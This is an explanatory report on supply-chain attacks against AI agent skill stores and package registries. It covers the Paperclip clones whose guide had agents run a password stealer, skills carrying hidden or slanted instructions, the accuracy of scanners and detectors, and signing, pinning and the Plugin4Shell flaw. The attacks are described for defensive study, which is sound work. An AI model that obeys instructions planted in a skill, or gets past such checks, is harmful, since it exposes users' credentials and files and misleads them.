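3. On July 11 the attacker added an installation guide to the skills. It called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and had agents download and run a program that stole passwords and keys. That day the leading skill was eighth on the store's list of trending skills.
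4. Late on August 1, Zenity found the skills still trending. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of its report.

The prefix `getpaperclipai` correctly identified the account that owned the skills. A rule against similar spellings would have missed this prefix because the difference was a whole word. A minimum account age of one week might have delayed the first listing, but this attacker waited nine days before adding the malicious guide.

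Outsiders caught one of the same attacker's malicious packages on PyPI in under two hours and another within an hour, while the skills carried malicious instructions for three weeks. The comparison is not quite fair to skills.sh because the PyPI packages contained the password stealer itself, while the skills only contained instructions for getting it. The difference also reflects how many people already watch PyPI for new malware.

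### Installs, stars and reviews

The Paperclip skills showed more than 1.7 million installs by the time they were removed. Zenity reached that total by adding up the figures for a family of related skills that referred to one another and had shared a repository. The total doesn't measure the number of victims, because Vercel counts installs rather than people, and nobody knows how many of the installs were genuine.

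Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* reports that people tried to inflate their install counts within days of the store's launch. Vercel responded by building an agent that looks for suspicious patterns, such as installs that arrive evenly around the clock or a sudden rise that no post or tutorial explains. A person then decides whether to reduce a skill's count or exclude it. The clones trended for most of July despite this system, so either it missed fake installs or a great many people had installed malware, in which case a high count was no sign of safety.

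Even genuine install counts can mislead. Every install before July 11 was of a harmless version, but the entry kept its total when the text changed. A store could instead show how often people had installed the current text, though popular skills would then look new after every correction. Packages have the same weakness, which affected users of `event-stream`.

Popular entries still seem safer on average than obscure ones, but the evidence for this has weakened since Snyk's reassuring scan of the most used skills on skills.sh. Zenity (2026) describes another malicious skill that went undetected for several months, gained over 250,000 installs and reached the top 150 on a leading registry. Following a lead from a different malicious skill, Zenity's researchers found hundreds of empty package names reserved, apparently for later use.

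OpenClaw's *Security audits* lists downloads and stars among the "trust signals" to check before installing a skill from ClawHub, along with the skill's owner, source and audit results. ClawHub forbids publishers from inflating download and star counts. But according to Rankiteo's *OpenClaw*, researchers at the security firm Silverfort found an unprotected connection to ClawHub's server that let them manipulate the rankings. ClawHub has since closed the connection.

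Reviews are also unreliable if the reviewer can't detect the harm. A shopper whose agent used the SkillShift skill might well give it five stars. At one store, agents themselves rate skills after using them, according to agentskill.sh's *Publish your skills. Grow your audience*. A malicious skill could include an instruction to leave a good review.

### Letting people choose what goes in

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* argues that organizations should use curated collections, which accept only entries that somebody has approved, and keep agents that do sensitive work away from ClawHub, skills.sh and similar stores. The security firm bases this advice on its own attempts to get malicious skills past automated checks. An attacker can run a public scanner privately and adjust a skill until it passes, so Trail of Bits wants people to decide where skills come from and who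 may change them. It also recommends pinning each skill to a specific version.

The firm maintains its own curated collection, so it has some stake in the argument, but its reasoning is sound. An attacker can't practice against a human reviewer as easily as against a program, and the maintainers of a small collection don't need to accept work from strangers.

Open stores object to publisher checks mainly because of the work involved. Vercel had tracked more than 45,000 skills when it described its leaderboard, and it wants anyone to be able to list a skill without staff reviewing every install. It tells users that they are ultimately responsible for reading a skill and deciding whether to trust its publisher. skills.sh's *Documentation* describes routine security audits but gives no guarantee for any skill. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* direct users who have a problem with a skill to the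 author's repository, which is little help if the author published it as an attack.

A rough calculation suggests that reviewing new listings would be expensive but not prohibitively so. ClawHub grew by nearly 32,000 listings between March and late June, or roughly 300 a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy about nine people full-time. A large company could pay for that, but volunteers could not. Every update would also need another review, and authors would have to wait, as AIR did for a few days.

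Human review does not guarantee a safe collection either, because its quality depends on the rules reviewers apply. Maintainers accepted AIR's skill before its linked page became malicious.

Two such rules would have helped in these cases. If a curator distributes a saved copy of each skill and reviews every update, a clone that is clean when it arrives stays clean for the collection's users, whatever its author does later. To stop AIR's skill, the curator would have had to refuse instructions that depend on a live web page, and many useful skills include such instructions.

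## Can automated scanning find a malicious prompt?

Human review of every new skill and update would be expensive, so the large registries rely mainly on scanners, programs that examine an entry and label it safe or suspicious. Scanners are good at recognizing malware that attackers reuse, but they also flag many harmless skills. When a skill does harm by giving slanted advice, it contains little that a scanner can detect.

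### How package scanners work

The simplest scanners look for malware that somebody has already analyzed. They compare a file's hash with the hashes of known malicious files, or search the file for a signature, a sequence of bytes typical of one malware family. VirusTotal combines about seventy services of this kind, according to *ClawHub Security Signals*. Signatures rarely match harmless files, but they miss new malware.

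Other scanners search for suspicious patterns, such as an install script that downloads a program and runs it. Some also trace data through the code, which can reveal a program that reads a password file, encodes the passwords and sends them to an unfamiliar server. That combination deserves a closer look, although many programs read a password file or send a web request. These scanners can catch malware nobody has seen before, but they also produce more false alarms, because installers and backup tools do many of the same things.

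A third method is to install the package on an isolated machine and record which files it opens, which commands it runs and which servers it contacts. This can expose encrypted code once it runs, but not code that stays dormant during the test, as `flatmap-stream` did on any machine that wasn't building the Copay wallet.

### Why PyPI wanted so few false alarms

Duc-Ly Vu, Zachary Newman and John Speed Meyers interviewed PyPI's administrators for *Bad Snakes* (2023). The administrators considered a false positive rate of even 0.1% too high for a malware scanner, given the number of releases that might set off an alarm. The tools the researchers tested wrongly flagged 15% to 97% of harmless packages. Stricter settings reduced the false alarms, but the tools then caught too little malware to be useful.

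Outside security researchers ran their own scanners, reviewed the results and reported the convincing ones. PyPI still depends on such reports. Since 2024 its administrators have also been able to quarantine a suspicious project, which stops people from installing it until somebody has checked it. They can therefore act on a report quickly without deleting a harmless project by mistake.

The administrators' standard makes more sense after a short calculation. Suppose a store has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed in January 2026. A scanner catches 90% of the malicious skills, which is its recall, and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of its flags that are right is:

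*pr* / ( *pr* + (1 − *p*)*f* )

| Prevalence | False positive rate | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 5% | 144 of 160 | 4,992 | 2.8% |
| 0.16% | 0.1% | 144 of 160 | 100 | 59% |
| 11.9% | 5% | 10,710 of 11,900 | 4,405 | 71% |

The 11.9% is Koi's figure for ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign. If a scanner looks excellent during an attack, nearly all its alarms could still be false a few months later, even if the scanner hasn't changed.

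How much this matters depends on what the store does with flagged skills. At 0.16% prevalence and a 5% false positive rate, a store that blocked every flagged skill would turn away about 35 harmless skills for each malicious one. If a person checked the flagged skills instead, they would have to review only about a twentieth of the 100,000 skills.

### The scanners on ClawHub and skills.sh

ClawHub added scanning in February 2026, after the first attacks. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computed a hash of each skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal had no analysis of the skill, its Code Insight service had Google's Gemini model read the whole folder, starting with SKILL.md, and summarize what the skill actually did. ClawHub approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill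 daily. OpenClaw warned at the time that a skill that used plain language to make an agent misbehave would not trigger a virus signature.

By June, OpenClaw had a longer procedure for each new version of a skill:

1. Three scanners examine it. ClawHub's own rules search for dangerous patterns, and VirusTotal looks for malware. SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA, combines rules with a model that looks for hidden instructions, excessive powers and differences between what a skill claims to do and what it does.
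2. An OpenAI Codex agent called ClawScan receives the results, together with information about the skill's origin and moderation history. It decides whether the skill is clean, suspicious or malicious.
3. ClawHub publishes the verdict with a Skill Card, which lists the skill's publisher, abilities and source.

As in Xiong and Zhang's crawl, the scanners in *ClawHub Security Signals* rarely agreed, and all three flagged only 468 of the 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged almost half of the skills, but only 14 of the 206 that ClawScan finally classified as malicious. VirusTotal flagged 150 of those 206. None of the three scanners flagged another 50, which ClawScan classified as malicious based on the other information.

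These results show that the scanners check for different things, but they don't measure accuracy, because ClawScan's verdict comes from a model that had seen the scanners' results. SkillSpector gave its maximum risk score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, but ClawScan passed it because the skill openly described what it did. A remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, got a "suspicious" verdict because it also accepted commands through Telegram without properly disclosing this.

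ClawScan labeled 25,504 skills (37.8%) suspicious. The label means users should review a skill before trusting it, and ClawHub can apply the label without wrongly blocking thousands of honest authors. But users then have to work out which warnings are false alarms, and a warning that appears on more than a third of skills is easy to ignore.

Three security companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, scan the listings on skills.sh. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the site hides skills flagged as malicious from its leaderboard and search results. Someone with a direct link can still open the page, which shows a warning, and the installer shows the audit results before adding a skill. Gen Agent Trust Hub's report *security-review* (2026) passed a developer checklist that contained examples of insecure code, because the checklist presented them as mistakes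 to avoid. A simple search for dangerous code might have flagged them.

Snyk's scanner combines fixed rules with several models that assess a skill's text and code. Snyk's *Securing the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the detectors for critical problems caught 90–100% of confirmed malicious skills. The scanner flagged none of 100 popular skills on skills.sh, but that sample is too small to establish a false positive rate near zero. A scanner with a 3% false positive rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. If that scanner caught 90% of malicious skills, and 0.16% of all skills were malicious, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct.

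### What the detector tests found

Larger tests exist, but each uses a different mix of skills. *MalSkillBench* has the most malicious skills, with 3,944. A model generated 3,214 of these, and the researchers ran each one in an isolated environment to confirm that the attack worked. Another 703 were real attacks, and 27 came from the test files of existing scanners. Its 4,000 harmless skills were the most downloaded on ClawHub.

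The other tests introduced new detectors. *MalSkills* picks out sensitive operations in each file of a skill, links them in a graph and has a model judge the whole. This helps catch attacks whose parts look innocent separately. In one example, the instructions ask for a diagnostic report, a settings file copies cloud credentials into it, and a script uploads the result. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a scanner could work without a model, using patterns, statistics and data tracing.

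*From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to translate a skill's instructions into Python-like code. "Read this key and upload it" becomes one statement that reads a file and another that sends its contents to a server. The paper's detector, SCS, can then trace data from the instructions into the bundled scripts and back. It caught a presentation skill with a mandatory "backup" step that ran a script to send the user's file to an outside server. The five models tested each translated 92.5–94.5% of a sample of 400 instructions correctly.

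The last column of this table applies each detector's results to a store where 0.16% of skills are malicious:

| Detector | Malicious and harmless skills in the test | Recall | False positive rate | Share of flags that would be right | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a model | 3,944 and 4,000 | 98.4% | 23.4% | 0.7% | *MalSkillBench* |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a model | 3,944 and 4,000 | 92.7% | 36.6% | 0.4% | *MalSkillBench* |
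| AI-Infra-Guard | 3,944 and 4,000 | 86.6% | 15.5% | 0.9% | *MalSkillBench* |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 3,944 and 4,000 | 28.7% | 2.1% | 2% | *MalSkillBench* |
| VirusTotal | 3,944 and 4,000 | 21.6% | 0.1% | 26% | *MalSkillBench* |
| MalSkills | 100 and 100 | 92% | 5% | 3% | *MalSkills* |
| SkillsMetric | 266 and 2,000 | 62.4% | About 4.8% | 2% | Chen and colleagues |
| SCS, average of five models | 117 and 117 | 95.2% | About 24% | 0.6% | Zhao and colleagues |

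The two approximate rates are derived from other figures in the papers. Only VirusTotal came close to the standard that PyPI's administrators had rejected as too lax, and it missed nearly four-fifths of the malicious skills. Its false positive rate is also artificially low, because the harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

A detector's results can vary widely between tests. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, MalSkills wrongly flagged 14% of harmless skills in its own test. When Zhao and colleagues ran it with the same model on their sample, its accuracy and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 74%. They took many of their malicious skills from the MalSkills collection, so the attacks were not all new. They don't explain the difference, which might come from the harmless skills they chose or from how they counted uncertain verdicts.

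But the low percentages in the last column are probably too pessimistic. At a 5% false positive rate, *MalSkills* would have raised about 7,500 false alarms when it scanned 150,108 real skills, but at most 220 of its flags were wrong. Based on their test results, Zhao and colleagues would have expected more than 15,000 false alarms on ClawHub, but they got only 2,473 flags, of which they confirmed 627 (25%).

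The harmless skills in the tests were mostly popular ones, which may be more likely to install programs, use passwords or contact servers. An ordinary store contains thousands of style guides and other simple texts that give a detector little to flag. So a reviewer in a real store may waste less time on false alarms than the tests suggest. Neither field study reviewed all the skills its detector had passed, so the number of malicious skills the detectors missed is unknown.

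### Are malicious instructions harder to catch than scripts?

Most scanners do find malicious instructions harder to catch. *MalSkillBench* separates skills with malicious code from those with malicious instructions and from those that need both:

| Scanner | Recall: code | Recall: instructions | Recall: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% |
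| Cisco, with a model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% |
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% |

Sentry's scanner is the exception. According to the paper's abstract, the strongest detector "collapses" on malicious instructions, but it scored 97.6% on them in the detailed results. That score came with false alarms on almost a quarter of harmless skills. Ordinary skills also tell an agent what role to play and how to answer, so a scanner that treats such instructions as suspicious will flag many harmless skills.

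Detection rates for instructions vary widely around the average. Some of these skills told the agent to steal files or install malware, which are actions a scanner can recognize. Others put biased or false content into the agent's answers, and AI-Infra-Guard caught only 35.8% of those, while Cisco's scanner caught 32.1%.

The test may also be too easy, because the researchers included an instruction attack if the agent either obeyed it or noticed it and refused. Some of the attacks were therefore ones that a model had already recognized. Even by this generous standard, only 75.8% of the generated instruction attacks passed the check, compared with 94.5% of the code attacks. The real attacks provide little evidence about instruction attacks, since just 12 of the 703 tried to change the agent's goals, identity, rules or answers.

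Some harmful code is hard to catch too. Chen and colleagues detected 93% of the skills that stole data but none of the 11 that destroyed the user's files, because a command to delete a folder looks the same in an attack as in a cleanup tool. They caught five of 12 prompt-injection attacks, all of which contained blocks of code. The samples are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but every operation or sentence in the missed attacks could also appear in a legitimate skill.

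Scanners built for packages did poorly on skills in the *MalSkillBench* tests. Datadog's GuardDog caught 15.4% of the malicious skills with few false alarms. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% but also flagged nearly 90% of the harmless ones. Prompt-injection detectors had the same problem, and one of them, Attention Tracker, flagged every skill in the test. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection detector caught more malicious skills, but the combinations that caught nearly all of them also flagged most of the harmless ones.

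For ordinary prompts, the most worrying result is still from SkillShift, where none of six detectors could distinguish the slanted shopping advice from the original. Zhao and colleagues' method would probably not help, because it translates operations such as reading files, running commands and sending data into code, and is designed to ignore formatting guidance and general task descriptions. A sentence about which qualities matter most in a running shoe would probably produce no code to analyze.

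### Running the same task with and without the skill

Another way to examine a skill is to watch what changes when an agent uses it. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSentry*, treat this as a controlled experiment:

1. A model works out what the skill needs to do for its advertised task. It also reads the skill's files, looks for anything that might go further and plans a test for each suspicion.
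2. The system prepares two simulated environments. One contains only what the task requires. The other also contains bait, such as a fake password or private file, chosen to set off the suspected behavior.
3. An agent performs the task in each environment, once with the skill and once without it.
4. The system compares the agent's actions and any changes to files or settings. It discards effects that also occurred without the skill, then checks whether the remaining ones really happened and whether the task required them.

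According to its text, one skill, `oura-briefing`, would delete temporary files only after the user agreed. A scanner that only read the skill treated this as true. During the SkillSentry test, the skill deleted files without asking, and the same files remained when the agent worked without it. This might have been a programming mistake, but the user would still have lost the files.

SkillSentry caught 94.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. On another collection, SkillTrustBench, it caught 96.1% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. If 0.16% of skills were malicious, only about 4–6% of those it flagged would actually be malicious, so even this method would need someone to check the results.

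Reading alone sometimes worked just as well. Skill Vetter, a set of instructions a model follows to inspect a skill, caught 98.7% of the MalSkillBench attacks with a false positive rate of 3.9%. But it wrongly flagged 49.5% of the harmless skills in SkillTrustBench. It also caught at most 22% of the attacks in each of four collections that researchers had rewritten to avoid detection. SkillSentry, which is less affected by changes to how a skill looks because it measures what the skill does, caught between 76% and 100%.

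On a sample of 200 skills, the test took about two minutes and 188,000 input tokens per skill, while SkillSpector's fixed rules took just over two seconds and used no model. A store could reserve the test for skills that a faster scanner had flagged, but it would then miss whatever the faster scanner had missed.

It also depends on knowing what to look for. When Li and colleagues ran skills without first reading the files for clues, recall fell to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. The samples were probably small, given the round percentages, but the fall is too large to dismiss. An attack triggered only by a certain date, a certain customer or a later change to a linked page may never start during the test. If SkillSentry finds signs of such a condition but can't create it, it reports the case as unresolved, and the store has to decide whether to list the skill. A prompt poisoned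 to act only under certain conditions might not be flagged at all.

A cautious test agent can also hide an attack. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 run 150 skills containing malicious code in an environment with fake credentials. The credentials leaked in only one run. Not every skill was designed to steal them, and the model often recognized the danger. A store that checked only for leaked credentials would have passed nearly all 150 skills, which might then do harm when run by a less careful model. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked the credentials in 12 of 236 runs, though on a somewhat different set of skills.

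SkillSentry's main limitation for plain prompts is that it counts actions and changes but not opinions. A store could adapt the method by comparing a model's answers with and without the prompt, but a person would still have to decide which differences were improper.

### What got past ClawHub's scanners

Unit 42 searched ClawHub for malicious skills between February and May 2026 and found five that users could still download, although VirusTotal and ClawScan were already screening skills there. Two of them, `money-radar` and `letssendit`, were financial schemes that relied on instructions to the agent. The other three delivered ordinary malware, which scanners should be better at catching.

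Two of those three posed as assistants for TradingView, a charting service for traders. One account published both on May 17, and both used the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 ClawHavoc skills. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and had no verdict on the other. The third skill, `omnicogg`, was available in mid-May with a clean result from VirusTotal, although the security company JFrog had publicly reported it in March. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

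Five skills are very few in a registry of more than 60,000, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many it examined, so we can't calculate a miss rate. *MalSkills* reports 400 confirmed malicious skills, 262 of them in ClawHub, skills.sh and Skills Directory, three registries that already had or advertised security checks. ClawHub had 230 of the 262.

Trail of Bits got malicious skills past every scanner it tried, including those on ClawHub and skills.sh. It concluded that no amount of scanning can reliably detect malicious skills.

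The best argument for scanning is that most malicious skills found so far came from people who uploaded the same attack repeatedly. Two publishers uploaded 552 of the 627 malicious skills that Zhao and colleagues confirmed on ClawHub. All 552 were gone from the public registry by July 15, but the study doesn't establish whether scanners or people were responsible. In *MalSkillBench*, VirusTotal detected 99.3% of the 609 real skills that delivered malware, but many of these attacks were already public, so its engines may have been updated to detect them.

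A store that catches one copy of a malicious prompt can search for the rest and ban the account, which makes bulk attacks harder to repeat. The same scanner caught only three of the benchmark's 33 real skills that stole credentials directly.

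## What would a signature on a prompt prove?

A signature is evidence of where a file came from. Software can check that far more reliably than a scanner can detect harm in the file's contents. npm and PyPI have both built signing into how projects publish, but several malicious packages in 2026 had valid signatures.

### Hashes, signatures and attestations

Anyone who knows a file's correct hash can check a copy from any source, as npm's client does with the hashes in its lock file. But if a website displays the hash next to the file, an attacker who breaks into the site can replace both.

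To sign a file, the publisher combines its hash with a private key that nobody else has. Anyone can check the result with the matching public key:

signature = Sign( private key, hash of the file )

valid or invalid = Verify( public key, hash of the file, signature )

An intruder who replaces the file can't make a valid signature for it without the private key, but users still have to find out whose public key they are using. PyPI used to accept signatures made with PGP, an encryption tool that left maintainers to look after their own keys. It has since removed those signatures, and PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations in November 2024.

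deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* lists what a provenance attestation contains: the repository and commit behind the build, details of the build process, and the date the statement entered a public log. Attestations usually come with trusted publishing. According to Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), most projects that already used it on PyPI didn't have to change anything to get them.

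These tools let a user check that a file is unchanged since its publisher signed it, that it came from a given publisher, and that a build service made it from a given source. A file that passes all of these checks can still steal passwords.

### One release from source code to download

Suppose the maintainer of a Python date library keeps the source on GitHub and publishes on PyPI. A release goes like this:

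1. The maintainer tells PyPI, once, which GitHub repository may publish the library and which workflow (a file of build instructions) it will use.
2. For each release, GitHub's build service fetches the source at one commit and builds the package file.
3. GitHub gives the running job an identity token, a short-lived signed statement of which repository and workflow the job belongs to.
4. The job creates a temporary key and sends the token to Sigstore, a free public signing service. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to that repository and workflow. The job signs an attestation containing the file's hash, then discards the key.
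5. A public log called Rekor keeps a permanent entry for the signature, so nobody can sign in the project's name without leaving a trace.
6. The job uploads the file and the attestation. PyPI checks that they match each other and that they come from the repository the maintainer named.
7. The user's installer downloads the file and compares its hash with the one in the lock file. A tool that also checks attestations verifies the certificate and the log entry, then confirms that the repository is the expected one.

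According to Sigstore, the maintainer never handles a signing key. PEP 740, a Python standards document, defines how PyPI stores and serves the attestations. npm's process is similar, and its `npm audit signatures` command checks the attestations of packages a developer has installed.

A tool must check that an attestation names the right repository, not just that it is valid, because an impostor can obtain a valid attestation for a package built from their own repository.

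The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades builds by how hard they are to tamper with. Build Level 2 requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the provenance. Level 3 adds isolation, so one build can't alter another or reach the signing key. In its analysis of the TanStack attack, SLSA (2026) puts npm's built-in provenance at Level 2. Level 2 is enough to expose a dependency confusion attack like Birsan's, because an outsider can't produce provenance from a company's own repository. But users still have to trust each project's developers to set up their builds safely.

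### How many releases have attestations?

The public figures for attestations on PyPI date from their launch in November 2024. By then, projects had uploaded over 20,000, and just over 5% of the 360 most downloaded projects were publishing them, according to Sigstore. This was a small start, since PyPI had received 241,000 files in February 2024 alone. By October 2025, it was receiving 377,000 files a month, and PyPI (2025) reports that the share arriving through trusted publishing had also grown. The share with attestations has presumably risen too.

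For npm, there is only a rough minimum for how many packages use trusted publishing. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in trusted publishing that exposed more than 1,500 packages with 10 million downloads. Presumably at least that many of npm's millions of packages had set up the feature, but the true number could be far higher.

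At 2024 adoption levels, a company that refused every package without an attestation would have lost about 95% of PyPI's most popular projects. A more practical rule is to watch for projects that stop providing attestations. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses how attackers uploaded malicious releases of a Python project directly to PyPI. If the project had used trusted publishing with attestations, people whose lock files contained the attestation data would have noticed something odd.

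### Valid attestations on malicious packages

The rule would not have helped against the attack on TanStack in May 2026. GitHub's security advisory on the attack, *GHSA-G7CV-RXG3-HMPX* (2026), confirms that the malicious versions reached npm through the project's own trusted publishing setup. The attacker had not modified the publishing workflow. According to SLSA, the attestations correctly named TanStack's repository, workflow and build service, and nobody could have told them apart from those on legitimate releases.

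According to TanStack's postmortem, as reposted by traeai, the packages were published even though the workflow had skipped its publishing step because the tests had failed. Once a project has set up trusted publishing, any code that runs in the workflow can obtain a publishing token, and nobody reviews the individual releases.

In the `keyv` attack, the attacker controlled the maintainer's account and could work more openly. Datadog Security Labs traces the start to 09:02 UTC on August 4, when an unsigned commit added the malware and a malicious install script to `keyv`'s own source repository. The attacker then used GitHub's build service to make the releases in the normal way. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026) confirms that the releases had valid, signed attestations, and notes that "provenance attests build integrity, not source integrity". Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) identified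 11 malicious releases that day. At 11:16 UTC, eight of them were still marked as the latest version, which npm installs by default.

Both sets of attestations were valid, but users could have drawn different conclusions from them:

| What a user might conclude | TanStack, May | `keyv`, August |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged since publication | True | True |
| It came from the project's own build process | True | True |
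| It contains only what the named source would produce | False | True |
| It is harmless | False | False |

An independent rebuild of the same commit on a clean machine would have exposed the TanStack malware, because the result would have lacked the malicious file. According to SLSA, a Level 3 build service would have blocked the attack by preventing an outsider from using a pull request to plant files for a later release. A simpler precaution would have been an alert whenever a failed build published something, as both of TanStack's failed builds did.

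None of this would have stopped the `keyv` releases, because a clean rebuild would have reproduced the malware. The defense has to come earlier, when somebody changes the source. SLSA's Source Track records who made a change and whether it went through the required review, so a user could refuse releases built from unreviewed code. But many packages have only one active maintainer, so nobody else can review changes. An attacker with full control of a repository may also be able to turn off the review rule.

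Similar attacks followed. On August 28, attackers published ten malicious versions of OpenAPI React Query Codegen, all with valid provenance, according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, reports another case in September.

### Provenance without a build

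Packages need provenance partly because the file people install often differs from the source, since build tools combine, translate and compress the code. A prompt usually has no build step, so the user receives the same sentences the author wrote. If the author keeps the prompt in a public repository, anybody can compare it directly with the published copy. That comparison would reveal malware that appears only in the published copy, as it did at TanStack.

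A signature could still prove who wrote a prompt and how it has changed, and a signed change history could be quite useful. If the prompt for a history tutor gained a paragraph last week, a reviewer could read just that paragraph and ask the author about it. SLSA's Source Track covers this kind of record, so it suits prompts better than SLSA's build levels do.

The `keyv` attack, however, would work just as well on a prompt. A thief with access to the author's account can save a new version, and a system that signs whatever the account submits will sign it. If the author instead kept a signing key on a separate device, a stolen ClawHub token or LangSmith key would not be enough to sign a new version.

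Signatures are also of little help to a user who doesn't know which publisher to expect. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones could have signed every skill as `getpaperclipai`. Users who checked the valid signatures would have learned only that `getpaperclipai` published the skills, which the listing already showed.

What a signature can add depends on whether the store hosts the files or only indexes them. ClawHub hosts its skill files, so it could sign each version it accepts, and users could then verify copies they got from other sites. A store that only indexes other people's repositories could sign the hash of the version it scanned. An installer that checked the downloaded files against this hash would catch any edit made after the scan, though the store couldn't prevent the edit.

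Users of a custom GPT never receive its instructions, so they have no text to compare with a signed hash. OpenAI could still publish a hash of each custom GPT's instructions, so that users could see when the instructions had changed, though not how.

### What a record would have to cover

The developer from the first section, who is building a customer-service chatbot, finds a prompt for handling returns. It comes with a file of sample replies and a script for calculating refunds. It also includes an instruction for the model to look up the return deadline on a delivery company's web page. A reviewer tries the prompt with all of these parts on Monday and approves it.

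A signature on the text alone would not preserve what the reviewer saw. In the formula reply = *M*( *T*(*p*, *c*, *u*), *s* ), the text is only *p*. A fuller record would list every part that can affect a reply, with a hash where possible, and the store or the author would sign the list:

| Part | What the record would contain | Can the store sign it? |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (*p*) | Hash of the text | Yes |
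| Sample replies and refund script | Hash of each file | Yes, if it holds or fetches the files |
| Packages that the script needs | Exact versions and hashes | Yes |
| Sampling settings (*s*) | The values used in the review | Yes, but the application can use others |
| Chat template (*T*) | Hash of the template | Only if the model's template is public |
| Model (*M*), downloaded | Hash of the model files | Yes |
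| Model (*M*), hosted by a provider | The provider's name for the version | Only the name, not the model behind it |
| Delivery company's page (part of *c*) | Hash of a saved copy | The copy, but not the live page |
| Customer's messages (*u*) and the conversation so far (part of *c*) | Nothing | No, because they don't exist yet |

The signature protects only the list, so before each run the application would also have to hash every part it is about to use and compare the results with the list.

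Suppose that on Tuesday the delivery company shortens its return deadline from 30 days to 14. The prompt hasn't changed and its signature is still valid, but the chatbot now gives a different answer, which in this case is the right one. In AIR's experiment with `brand-landingpage`, a change to a linked page turned a harmless skill into a malicious one, and a signature on the skill would still have been valid.

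The developer could make the chatbot stop whenever the live page no longer matches the record, but it would then stop even when the company had only corrected a typo. Or he could use the saved copy, which would keep the chatbot's behavior stable but give customers the wrong deadline. A store could offer the saved copy and tell the developer when the original changes, but somebody would still have to read the new version.

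On Wednesday the provider updates its hosted model. The developer has no model files to hash, so he must rely on the provider to keep the old version available under its old name. Only the provider could sign a statement identifying the model that produced a reply. A developer who runs a downloaded model can check the model files and the template himself.

With a downloaded model, greedy decoding and a saved copy of the page, he should be able to repeat Monday's tests and get the same replies. That would help, because he would know the reviewer's results still applied. But customers will ask things the reviewer never tried. A conditionally poisoned prompt would match its signed record every time and still mislead customers who asked about its target.

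### Pinning

Lock files and LangSmith's commit hashes both pin a dependency, which means they fix it to one exact version. For skills in a Git repository, the pin is normally a commit hash, which covers the whole folder. A user who had pinned a Paperclip clone before July 11 would have kept the harmless version after the attacker added the malicious guide.

A pin preserves whatever version the user chose, including a bad one. A developer who first installed TanStack's packages during the attack could have recorded the malicious versions in a new lock file. GitHub's advisory told users to delete their lock files and reinstall, and to pin each package to a version from before the attack until clean releases appeared. Users who pin a version also miss genuine corrections until they update, so they need some way to hear about new ones.

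A pinned commit can also come from outside the repository it names, as the TanStack malware showed. Each malicious package listed a dependency by the name of TanStack's GitHub repository and an exact commit hash, but the commit was in the attacker's fork, a personal copy of the repository that anyone can make. GitHub will supply a commit requested by its hash from any fork of the repository, so the attacker's code appeared to come from TanStack without the attacker needing permission to write to the genuine repository.

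The hash guaranteed which code the installer would get, but the repository's name did not show that its owner had accepted that code. Tools that fetch skills from GitHub by repository and commit could be vulnerable to the same trick. A careful store would also check that the commit is on one of the owner's branches.

### Agents that didn't check the pin

On September 17, 2026, three researchers at AIR disclosed a flaw in how coding agents install plugins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* covers Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

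The plugin marketplaces for these agents pin each plugin to a reviewed commit. The agents requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git allows different kinds of names for a version of the code, so the owner of a plugin's repository, or anyone who stole the owner's account, could choose names that made the request lead to other code. The agent would then install that code and report it as the pinned version.

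A user only needed to have a plugin from a marketplace that had followed the recommended procedure. The malicious code would run with the agent's access to the user's files and accounts, even if the user clicked on nothing and made no mistake.

The remedy is short. After fetching the code, the agent should find out which commit it actually has and stop if this differs from the pin. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, lists how the four companies had responded by September 21:

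| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

A marketplace can't fully solve this, because the agent fetches the code on the user's computer. AIR suggests marketplaces could limit plugins to code-hosting sites that reject names resembling a commit hash. In practice, this would mean accepting only GitHub, and it still wouldn't protect Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different version of the flaw.

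AIR has its own marketplace, so it again had a reason to emphasize the danger. But two of the companies changed their products in response, which is good evidence that the flaw was real. The mistake also seems easy to make, since four separate products had it.

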